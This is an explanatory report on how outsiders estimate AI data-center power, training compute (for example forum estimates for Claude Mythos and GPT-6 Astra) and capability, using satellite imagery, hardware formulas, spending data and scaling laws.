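| Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | January 2026 | 750 MW at end of 2025, 1,240 MW in November 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 690 MW in April, 1,320 MW in June |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville, Georgia | March 2026 ("borderline") | 760 MW in late 2026 |
| Meta Prometheus, Ohio | May 2026 | 810 MW in late 2026 |
| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | 880 MW in September, 1,180 MW in November |

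Four of the five sites missed their forecast dates, and New Carlisle probably did too. Colossus 2 was two to four months late and Abilene about four. The sites in Georgia and Ohio have not yet reached a gigawatt. Epoch AI based these forecasts partly on the companies' own schedules, which tend to be optimistic. The January forecast for Colossus 2 was probably more accurate because it was made only four months ahead and was based on equipment already arriving.

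### Fairwater and Amazon's buildings

The worst known error came when Epoch AI mistook the fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, which remove much more heat for their size because they evaporate water. The site has 172 fans, each 20 feet across, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*. They blow air over fins that cool liquid in a sealed loop. Because of the mistake, Epoch AI's model estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts, which Epoch AI recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size.

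Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now gives 369 megawatts of IT power for Building 1, based on filings, company statements and the chips the building is likely to use. That is about a quarter of the first estimate, which relied on the cooling model.

Epoch AI's forecasts for the whole site have changed too. In November 2025, its *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) predicted 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027 from four buildings of about a gigawatt each, but called the estimate more speculative than usual. The current projection is about 2.7 gigawatts in 2028 from eleven buildings, including 2,263 megawatts of IT power.

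Microsoft caused part of this change. It paused the second phase in January 2025, saying it needed to "evaluate scope and recent changes in technology", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft pauses construction on part of data center site*. By May 2026, images showed workers preparing the ground for nine new buildings in place of the original design. Images can reveal a pause like this within days, but not what the owner will build afterwards.

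Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside. One of these buildings can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips. The gap matters because Amazon's New Carlisle campus topped Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* in early November, with 1,037 megawatts of IT power. To assess Amazon's data centers, analysts have to rely more on chip counts, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects buildings without visible cooling to become less practical as chips use more power in the same space.

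### Sites outside the United States

Images matter more in countries where outsiders can't see permits. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI sites in China. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The northern zone has few cooling towers, so Cottier and Bye concluded that its buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips, which need far more cooling than ordinary servers. They counted only four buildings in the other two zones, with a combined IT power of 286 megawatts.

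Epoch AI also looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image seemed to show water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, several fans had colored "ghosts", which appear because a satellite records different colors at slightly different moments and a moving blade shifts in between. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation by August 2026. For the fourth, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* relies on a local government's September notice of completion and allows three months to install the servers.

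Epoch AI lists 170 megawatts for the three running buildings and 216 for all four, although the cooling equipment at all four could support 286. It multiplies each building's capacity by about 76 percent, the reported share of server racks in use in the surrounding development zone. Outsiders don't know whether Huawei's buildings are fuller or emptier than others in the zone.

Cottier and Bye estimate that the three buildings have computing capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (H100e), with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger has about 480 H100e per megawatt of IT power, compared with nearly 1,200 at Colossus 2, because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's. An analyst who estimated the site's power from its cooling towers and assumed it used Nvidia chips would overestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about 2.5.

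The Federation's guide uses images to check a company's claim about a data center in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 Khazna, a data center builder, announced that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt site in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 for the initial phase.

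### How much of the world the databases cover

As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. The interval is wide partly because the world total is an estimate from chip sales. The database has 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. A year earlier it had 13 sites, which held about 15 percent of all the AI chips delivered by then.

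Most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller or foreign sites. Epoch AI mostly lists data centers that will draw at least 100 megawatts, and most of its entries are American even though it uses a lower threshold abroad. Smaller data centers are harder to find because they may occupy ordinary commercial buildings.

SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, a commercial database, covers far more sites, though many of them do little or no AI work. The firm uses image recognition software to measure buildings and track construction, and combines the results with property records, permits and data from public records requests. Customers get a spreadsheet with forecasts to 2032. SemiAnalysis does not publish its error rates, so outsiders can judge the database's accuracy only from the figures the firm makes public.

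SemiAnalysis has done fairly well on those figures. Its chiller count at Colossus 2 was nearly the same as Epoch AI's. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) says that SemiAnalysis told customers about a new building at the site on June 23. This was probably the building whose half-finished roof Epoch AI saw in an image from eight days earlier. The paper also says that SemiAnalysis called Colossus 2 the first gigawatt data center in September 2025. That may be right for facility power, but New Carlisle was the only site above a gigawatt of IT power on Epoch AI's early November list.

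SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI now disagree about the future of Colossus 2, and outsiders will be able to check their forecasts. SemiAnalysis expects the site to add nearly 2 gigawatts in just under a year. In August 2026, Epoch AI projected that the whole site would have about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power in early 2027.

### What images cannot show

Satellites cannot see the chips inside a finished building. In late 2024 the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that this limits the usefulness of satellite images, because the number of chips, their type and their power use are hard to determine. Epoch AI's later results suggest that they were too pessimistic about power, at least for sites with visible cooling. Their point about chips is still largely right. Epoch AI infers the chip type from the owner's recent purchases, which works well when the owner buys mostly one kind of chip.

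Inferring chip types from ownership data risks circular reasoning, because Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips xAI owns comes from its analysis of xAI's data centers, and its figure for Amazon draws on Amazon's sites. Epoch AI therefore infers chip types only from the parts of its ownership data that have other sources. The Federation also suggests looking at images taken before the roof goes on, since the foundations can show how many rows of racks the owner plans to install.

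Cooling equipment also shows only how much power a site could use. Epoch AI estimates that sites use 60 to 80 percent of their capacity on average, because chips sit idle at times and need maintenance. Ordinary images cannot show how fast a cooling fan is turning, but thermal images might eventually narrow this range.

Images also don't show who is using the chips. OpenAI had planned to expand its Abilene site to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the plan, and Microsoft is now working with Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The new buildings would look like part of Stargate from above, and an analyst who attributed them to OpenAI would overstate the size of its site by more than three-quarters.

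It is even harder to tell from images what the users are doing. Training a model and answering customers' requests (inference) require the same cooling equipment, and a single site can do both at once. SemiAnalysis sells building-by-building estimates of how OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts are divided between training and inference, but it must get that split from something other than images. Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, share the chips at Colossus 2, and images from above don't show how many each has.

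## From computing capacity to the size of one training run

From contracts, permits and satellite images, an analyst can work out roughly how many chips a company is running. To estimate one training run, the analyst also needs to know how many of those chips worked on it, for how long, and at what share of their peak speed. The formula is

FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

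Developers of older models sometimes published most of the inputs. OpenAI wrote that iGPT-L, an image model from 2020, took about 2,500 V100-days, which is the work of 250 Nvidia V100 chips for ten days. A V100 can do 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. Epoch AI assumes 30 percent utilization, which gives

2,500 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

For GPT-4, outsiders had to rely on leaked data. Transformer reports that, according to SemiAnalysis's analysis of the leak, OpenAI used about 25,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips for 90 to 100 days to train the model. Running at peak 16-bit speed, those chips would have done about 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 95 days. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations therefore implies a utilization of about 33 percent.

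### An estimate for Claude Mythos

Anthropic has not published the training compute of Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026. Individual analysts have estimated it on online forums, and one of them started from electrical power. Anthropic had somewhere between 1 and 2 gigawatts in late 2025, and the analyst supposed that about 300 megawatts of it went to pretraining Mythos for three months. The steps are

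300 MW ≈ 200,000 H100s

200,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s ≈ 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at peak, in 8-bit arithmetic

4 × 10²⁰ × 0.4 × 7.9 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

Anthropic also uses many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips. About 300,000 of those would need similar power and have the same combined peak speed, so it makes little difference which of the two chips Anthropic used.

The analyst assumes 8-bit arithmetic based on indirect evidence from Nvidia's chip designs. On Nvidia's earlier chips, 8-bit arithmetic was twice as fast as 16-bit, but on the new Rubin generation it is 4.4 times as fast. Nvidia would probably not have designed Rubin that way unless its largest customers wanted to train in 8-bit.

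Changing one input at a time shows how much each one matters.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 16-bit | 0.6 × 10²⁷ | 8-bit | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Utilization | 30% | 0.9 × 10²⁷ | 50% | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Run length | 2 months | 0.8 × 10²⁷ | 6 months | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| Chips assigned (H100e) | 100,000 | 0.6 × 10²⁷ | 400,000 | 2.5 × 10²⁷ |
| All four together | | 0.16 × 10²⁷ | | 6.2 × 10²⁷ |

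The highest result is 40 times the lowest, but the four inputs are unlikely to all be off in the same direction. If their errors are independent, the typical range is about 4 × 10²⁶ to 2.6 × 10²⁷. The number of chips adds the most to the width of that range, and utilization, the input with the most published evidence, adds the least.

A second forum analyst at first guessed about 10²⁷, then lowered the figure to 5 × 10²⁶. This analyst started from the roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips that Amazon had running for Anthropic in November 2025, and assumed that a third of them worked on Mythos for three months at 30 percent utilization. The two analysts agree on the speed of the chips and the length of the run. Their results differ by a factor of 2.5 mainly because the first assumed the equivalent of 300,000 Trainium2 chips and the second about 167,000, and neither had direct evidence for the number.

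### The share of a fleet that goes to one run

In the higher estimate, Mythos used about 17 percent of the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI thinks Anthropic had at the end of 2025. This share is the hardest input to observe because a developer can move chips from experiments to a large training run, or from training to customer requests, without signing a contract or changing anything a satellite could see.

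The best evidence comes from company accounts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three developers spent on research compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind their released models. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The figures for the third developer, OpenAI, came from press reports of documents the company had shown to investors.

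| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released about one quarter later, because a developer pays for a model's training before the release. They then converted each model's training compute into dollars:

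cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For the Chinese companies, they assumed H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. Because of the slower connections, they assumed a lower utilization than usual for pretraining, 15 to 35 percent. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip per hour. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic would cost about $2.2 million at 25 percent utilization and $2 an hour, $1.2 million at 35 percent and $1.50, and $5.6 million at 15 percent and $3.00.

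OpenAI's total depends mostly on GPT-4.5. Epoch AI used satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, among other evidence, to estimate that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. The middle of each range, at about $2.10 per GPU-hour, gives a cost of roughly $390 million, about four-fifths of OpenAI's estimated spending on final runs in the period.

The MiniMax share is the least certain of the three. One video model, Hailuo 02, accounts for about 40 percent of the company's estimated training compute, and it could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving the Hailuo models out of the final runs lowers the share to 12.2 percent. That figure is too low because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on research for those models.

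MiniMax's research figure may also cover less than a full year. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI lists nearly the same figure, $142 million, for only the first nine months of 2025. If that is correct, MiniMax spent more over the full twelve months, and its 22.6 percent share is too high. Z.ai's share may also be slightly too high, because its disclosed figure covers payments to cloud companies but not the hardware it owns.

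OpenAI's audited accounts, since made public in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, show research and development costs of $7.81 billion for 2024. This is consistent with $5 billion for compute, which would leave $2.8 billion for staff, data and everything else. Even if the whole $7.81 billion had gone to compute, the share for final runs would only fall to about 6 percent. In 2025 these costs rose to $19.18 billion, of which $10.59 billion went to Microsoft, according to the technology news site TechSpot. Most of that was presumably for cloud computing, so OpenAI probably spent more on research compute than the $9 billion it had projected.

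All these shares measure dollars, and a dollar spent on a final run usually produces more arithmetic than a dollar spent on experiments. Chips used for experiments sit idle between jobs and during debugging, while engineers work hard to keep a final run busy. Suppose final runs take 10 percent of the spending at 40 percent utilization, and everything else runs at 20 percent. Final runs then account for

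(0.1 × 0.4) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 18 percent

of the operations, nearly twice their share of the spending.

A final training run can also use a large share of a company's chips for a few months but account for only a small share of its computing spending for the year. If the company's fleet stayed the same size all year, a run that used 40 percent of the chips for three months would use only 10 percent of the year's computing capacity.

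Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can copy methods that others have already tested. MiniMax fits that expectation, but Z.ai does not. The data cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they can't show whether the expectation is right, and an analyst has little basis for choosing between 10 and 20 percent for a fourth company.

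Anthropic's spending gives a check on the higher Mythos estimate. The Information reported that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025, and its gross margin implies another $2.7 billion spent on serving customers. A three-month run on 200,000 H100e uses about 440 million chip-hours, which would cost $660 million at $1.50 an hour. That is 16 percent of the $4.1 billion, inside the range that Denain and Wu found. Anthropic trained other models in 2025, so final runs would take a larger share of the budget in total. But some of the Mythos run may have fallen in 2026, when Anthropic's budget was much larger. Anthropic could therefore have afforded a run as large as the higher Mythos estimate, though an estimate half as large would pass the same test.

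### Why a fleet's size overstates its largest run

If Anthropic had used all 1.19 million H100e for one run for three months, the formula would give about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, six times the higher Mythos estimate. To do this, the company would have had to cut off its customers and stop its other research.

OpenAI faced this choice in 2025. Josh You estimated for Transformer that the company had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. He said that tying up around half its chips for three months would "be pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, 44 percent of OpenAI's computing was already going to customers.

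A fleet is also spread over many sites. Chips working on the same run must constantly exchange results, which is fastest inside one data center. In late 2025, analysts thought xAI's Colossus was the only site big enough for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Other developers would have had to link several sites, and the slower connections would have left chips waiting for results.

An analyst who assumes that a training run fits inside the developer's largest site may underestimate the run's size, because the developer can add a second site. But adding up the chips at both sites and assuming the usual utilization may give too high an estimate. Suppose a developer links two sites of 200,000 chips each and utilization falls from 40 to 30 percent. The linked run uses twice as many chips as a run at one site but does only 1.5 times as much work.

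Larger sites have reduced the need for this. The best recent example is GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Texas site. Epoch AI's March 2026 estimate put that site's capacity at the equivalent of about 200,000 GPUs of the same type. If OpenAI used only slightly more than 100,000, about half the site was free for other work, and assuming that the run used the whole site would have nearly doubled the estimated number of chips.

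Run length has limits too. A training run mostly keeps the methods it started with, while researchers find better methods and chipmakers sell better chips. A rival that starts later can therefore overtake a long run. By the estimates of Epoch AI, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance. Together these improve what a new run can achieve at a yearly rate of

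*g* = ln(3) + ln(1.35) ≈ 1.40

If a run must finish on a fixed date and lasts *T* years, its value is proportional to

*T* × *e*^(−*gT*)

A longer run does more arithmetic, but it has to start earlier, with worse methods and chips. The best length is *T* = 1 ÷ *g*, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. That is also Epoch AI's central estimate, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. In practice, runs can usefully last longer, because engineers can add newly delivered chips to a run that has already started. Outsiders who know only the final number of chips would then overestimate the run's total arithmetic, since a number that grew steadily from 100,000 to 300,000 averaged only 200,000.

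Frontier runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's fit to 38 models. If that trend continues, they will reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. On the same trend, a frontier run that finished in early 2026 would have lasted between five and six months. The forum analysts assumed only three months for Mythos. At the trend length, the same 200,000 chips would have done about 2.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

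Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to use more chips or more sites to keep training compute growing at the same pace.

### Counting the operations instead

Analysts don't need to know anything about chips if the developer has published the size of the model and of its training data. For language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words), the usual formula is

FLOP = 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

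The 6 is the approximate number of operations the software performs per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, it uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or four. If the developer goes through the data more than once, each token counts once per pass.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

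6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI prefers this method to the hardware formula where both are possible, because it needs no guess about utilization.

The shortcut assumes that every parameter takes part in the arithmetic. For the original Transformer, the 2017 translation model, this overstates the compute by about a third, because 62 million of its roughly 210 million parameters are in lookup tables. Using all the parameters gives 9.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the 7.5 billion tokens of training. Counting only those used in the arithmetic gives 6.8 × 10¹⁸, close to the 7.0 × 10¹⁸ that Epoch AI got by adding up the operations in each layer.

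The error can be much larger in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Only these active parameters belong in the formula, and using the total would overstate the compute 18-fold.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google rarely publish either number, so forum analysts also use the formula in reverse to estimate both from a run's total FLOP. Scaling studies suggest that when one parameter in eight is active, a developer gets the best result from about 120 training tokens per active parameter. If Mythos took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, it would have about 1.3 trillion active parameters, 10 trillion in all, and about 160 trillion tokens of training data. Elon Musk has said that xAI is training a model with 10 trillion parameters, so that size is plausible.

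This is a weak check, because analysts disagree about how many parameters are active. Many Chinese developers' models activate about one parameter in twenty or thirty, and some forum commenters think the leading American labs have moved toward similar fractions. At one in thirty, the best ratio is about 240 training tokens per active parameter, and a model with 10 trillion total parameters would need only 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even a reliable leak of a model's total size would therefore leave its training compute uncertain by a factor of about seven.

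Counting the tokens in the training data also leaves out most of post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates large amounts of text itself, which uses chips at a lower utilization than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumed that the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's o-series, its first reasoning models, used between 1 and 30 percent as much compute as pretraining the models they were built on. Transformer reported that the costs of the two stages were becoming comparable by late 2025. If Anthropic spent as much on reinforcement learning for Mythos as on pretraining, at 10 percent utilization instead of 40, reinforcement learning would have added a quarter to the FLOP count and raised the higher estimate to about 1.6 × 10²⁷.

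### Working backwards from test scores

When analysts know neither the hardware nor the size of a model, they can still estimate its training compute from how well it performs. Epoch AI collects scores on standard tests for models whose training compute is known, and for each test fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then finds the compute at which each curve matches the unknown model's score, and takes the median across all the tests as its estimate.

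Epoch AI measured the error by leaving out one model at a time and estimating its compute from the others.

| Model left out | Actual FLOP | Estimated FLOP | Estimate ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

Across all the models, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. That compares well with estimates from hardware when the chip count is a guess. But the models in the test used at most 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so applying the curves to a run of 10²⁷ FLOP means extending them to 26 times the largest run tested.

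The method estimates the compute an average developer would have needed to reach a given score. The DeepSeek-V2 estimate was too high because DeepSeek used unusually little compute for a model that good. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. But training methods keep improving, so the curves overstate the compute of newer models, which is why Epoch AI declined to use them for Gemini 2.0 Pro. It doesn't use them for reasoning models either, because those models also improve their scores by doing more computation when they answer. Nearly all leading models are now reasoning models, so the method is of little use for the newest ones.

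A disappointing model can lead to the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, apparently based on its test scores. The hardware figures Epoch AI used to estimate the cost of the same run, 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, imply far more. In 16-bit arithmetic at 30 percent utilization, even the smallest cluster and shortest run would give 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the middle of the ranges at 40 percent gives about 2.6 × 10²⁶. Many people found GPT-4.5 underwhelming at release. If OpenAI got less from the run than usual, the score method would have underestimated its computation.

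OpenAI's apparent growth rate depends on which figure is used. Between GPT-4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the size of its largest training run grew about sixfold a year by the lower figure and about 2.3-fold a year by the hardware figure. The hardware figure should carry more weight because it comes from evidence about the actual cluster.

Compute estimates based on test scores can also lead to circular reasoning. Suppose a researcher studies how much scores rise when training compute grows tenfold, using data that include models whose compute was inferred from their scores. Those models will sit close to the existing curve whatever their actual compute, which makes the relationship look tighter than it is. Epoch AI advises excluding such models from any study of compute and scores, and its database labels each model's estimation method so that users can remove them.

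Epoch AI looked for undisclosed runs above 10²⁵ FLOP partly by checking which models did well on public leaderboards, so a large run by a little-known developer that produced a poor model could easily be missing from its list.

### How the confidence grades work

Epoch AI labels an estimate "confident", "likely" or "speculative" depending on which facts are missing. If only the utilization is unknown, the estimate is still "confident", because the usual range of 30 to 50 percent changes the result little. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model trained on one V100 for a week, is "likely" because its developers did not report what kind of arithmetic the chip was doing, which could change the result fourfold. An estimate is usually "speculative" when both the hardware and the length of the run are guesses.

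Each model gets a single grade for its parameter count, data and compute, based on whichever is least certain. A model can therefore get a poor grade because its data is uncertain, even if its compute is well established.

The forum estimates for Mythos would count as speculative. Taken literally, that grade's factor of 31 would turn 1.3 × 10²⁷ into a range from about 4 × 10²⁵ to 4 × 10²⁸. The upper end is impossible if Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's fleet is right, because all 1.19 million H100e running for 8.6 months at 50 percent utilization would have reached only 2.7 × 10²⁸. Fleet estimates are most useful here as a ceiling, since they rule out the largest guesses even when they reveal little about the actual run.

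### What developers have disclosed since

Few disclosures could test these estimates. Epoch AI lists 33 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and rates nine as high-precision, fourteen as low-precision and ten as speculative. It gives no number for eight of the speculative ones, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the nine high-precision models comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Inflection, the American startup that announced the compute of Inflection-2, also said that its next model, Inflection-2.5, used 40 percent as much compute as GPT-4. Epoch AI assumes that Inflection-2.5 took at least the 10²⁵ FLOP of Inflection-2, because it performed better. GPT-4 would then have taken at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 20 percent above Epoch AI's estimate. This roughly supports the estimate, but Inflection did not train GPT-4 and may have relied on the same leak as other outsiders.

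Epoch AI inferred from test scores that Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the model cost "a few $10M's to train". If that means $40 million at $4 per chip-hour, with 16-bit arithmetic and 30 percent utilization, the run took 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it means $80 million at $2 per chip-hour, with 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization, the run took 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, but an estimate three times higher would also fall within it.

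Anthropic's prospectus combines compute and infrastructure costs on a single line, according to EconoTimes. Outsiders can use that total to judge whether the company could afford a training run of a given size, but not whether it carried one out.

In late 2025 Josh You estimated that developers would not complete a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. By September 2026 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, with a reported total just short of that number. Mythos came several months earlier, and the forum estimates of its size range from half of 10²⁷ FLOP to slightly above it.

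## From training compute to capability

Even if OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra took exactly 10²⁷ FLOP to train, outsiders would not know what the model can do. Researchers connect compute to performance with scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs of different sizes. These formulas estimate how accurately a model will predict the next word, which is only loosely related to whether it can repair a program or prove a theorem.

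### What a scaling law predicts

During pretraining, the software scores the model's predictions with a number called the loss. For each token, it calculates the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of these values. A loss of 1.85 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−1.85), or about 16 percent.

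The best-known scaling law comes from Chinchilla, a language model that Google DeepMind announced in 2022. Its researchers trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted the formula

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. DeepMind's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28.

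Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade a larger model against more data. DeepMind found that about 20 tokens per parameter worked best. Compute is then about 120*N*², so the model's size can be calculated from the budget.

| Training compute | Parameters | Tokens | A/N^a | B/D^b | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
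|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.29 trillion | 5.8 trillion | 0.052 | 0.110 | 1.851 | 15.7% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.91 trillion | 18 trillion | 0.035 | 0.079 | 1.804 | 16.5% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 0.024 | 0.058 | 1.771 | 17.0% |

Ten times more compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by about 2.5 percent. This removes 29 percent of the loss above the floor, the level that more compute can't get below. The next tenfold increase removes 29 percent of what is left above the floor, so steady progress requires compute to keep multiplying.

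The exact values are extrapolated, since Chinchilla took only about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is different for mixture-of-experts models.

### Why a lower loss does not show which tasks a model can do

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens in a document are easy or unimportant. Whether a model can solve a hard problem may depend on a few tokens that barely affect the average.

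The way tests are scored also makes capability harder to predict from compute. If a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 30 percent and the most likely wrong answer 31 percent, it gets no credit. A slightly larger model that reverses those two figures gets full credit. Researchers can predict fairly well how the probability of the right answer rises with compute, but the score also depends on the probability of each wrong answer, which changes much less regularly.

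A small improvement in accuracy per step can greatly raise a model's success rate on long tasks. If a model completes each step correctly 95 percent of the time and cannot recover from mistakes, it finishes a 50-step task 8 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it finishes 61 percent of the time.

Analysts therefore usually compare compute directly with test scores, without using the loss. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, plotted scores on two benchmarks (standard tests) against estimated training compute. Scores rose with compute on both, but recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 beat older ones trained with the same amount. The plots left out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because nobody had estimated their compute.

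### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any one benchmark is useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. Their formula is

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is now the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 2 and the model is one unit above the difficulty, it scores 88 percent. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and α that best match all the scores at once.

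Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. It also publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark, so readers can convert an ECI score into an expected test result.

Compute is not an input to the index, so analysts can use the index to test how much compute matters, as long as they exclude models whose compute estimates come from test scores.

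Ho and colleagues, most of whom work at Epoch AI, studied three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share nearly the same methods and data and differ mainly in compute. Capability rose by 0.12 to 0.20 units, averaging 0.168, each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). One unit is about 24 points on the ECI scale, so ten times as much compute corresponds to about 9 ECI points, or 7 to 11 across the three generations.

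The Llama 3.1 models show how rough the link between training compute and capability is. Meta trained them on about the same amount of text, so training compute grew roughly in proportion to model size. The 70-billion-parameter model used nearly nine times as much compute as the 8-billion one and scored 10 points higher. The 405-billion model used about six times as much as the 70-billion one and gained only 3.5 points.

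When the researchers fitted one line to every model with a compute estimate, they got a steeper slope of 0.22, or 12 points per tenfold increase. That slope overstates the effect of compute because newer models also use better methods.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that if training compute kept growing fivefold a year until 2030, the largest runs would use about 3,000 times as much as today's. At 9 points per tenfold increase, that growth alone would add about 32 points. The gap between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra was about 40 points.

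METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability by the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, a forum post, matched those lengths with Epoch AI's compute figures and found the relationship in its title. Ho and colleagues found that METR's task lengths closely track the capability scale that Ho and colleagues use. Combining their conversion between the two with the Llama slope implies that task length grows by a factor of about 4.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. The forum figure should be somewhat higher, because it too includes gains from better methods, not just from compute.

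### Effective compute and algorithmic progress

Better methods let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though much of it comes from better training data. They combine it with compute in one measure:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

The efficiency gain is how many times as much compute the old methods would have needed for the same result. If a developer uses 10²⁶ FLOP and its methods are six times as efficient as last year's, the effective compute is 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP relative to last year's methods.

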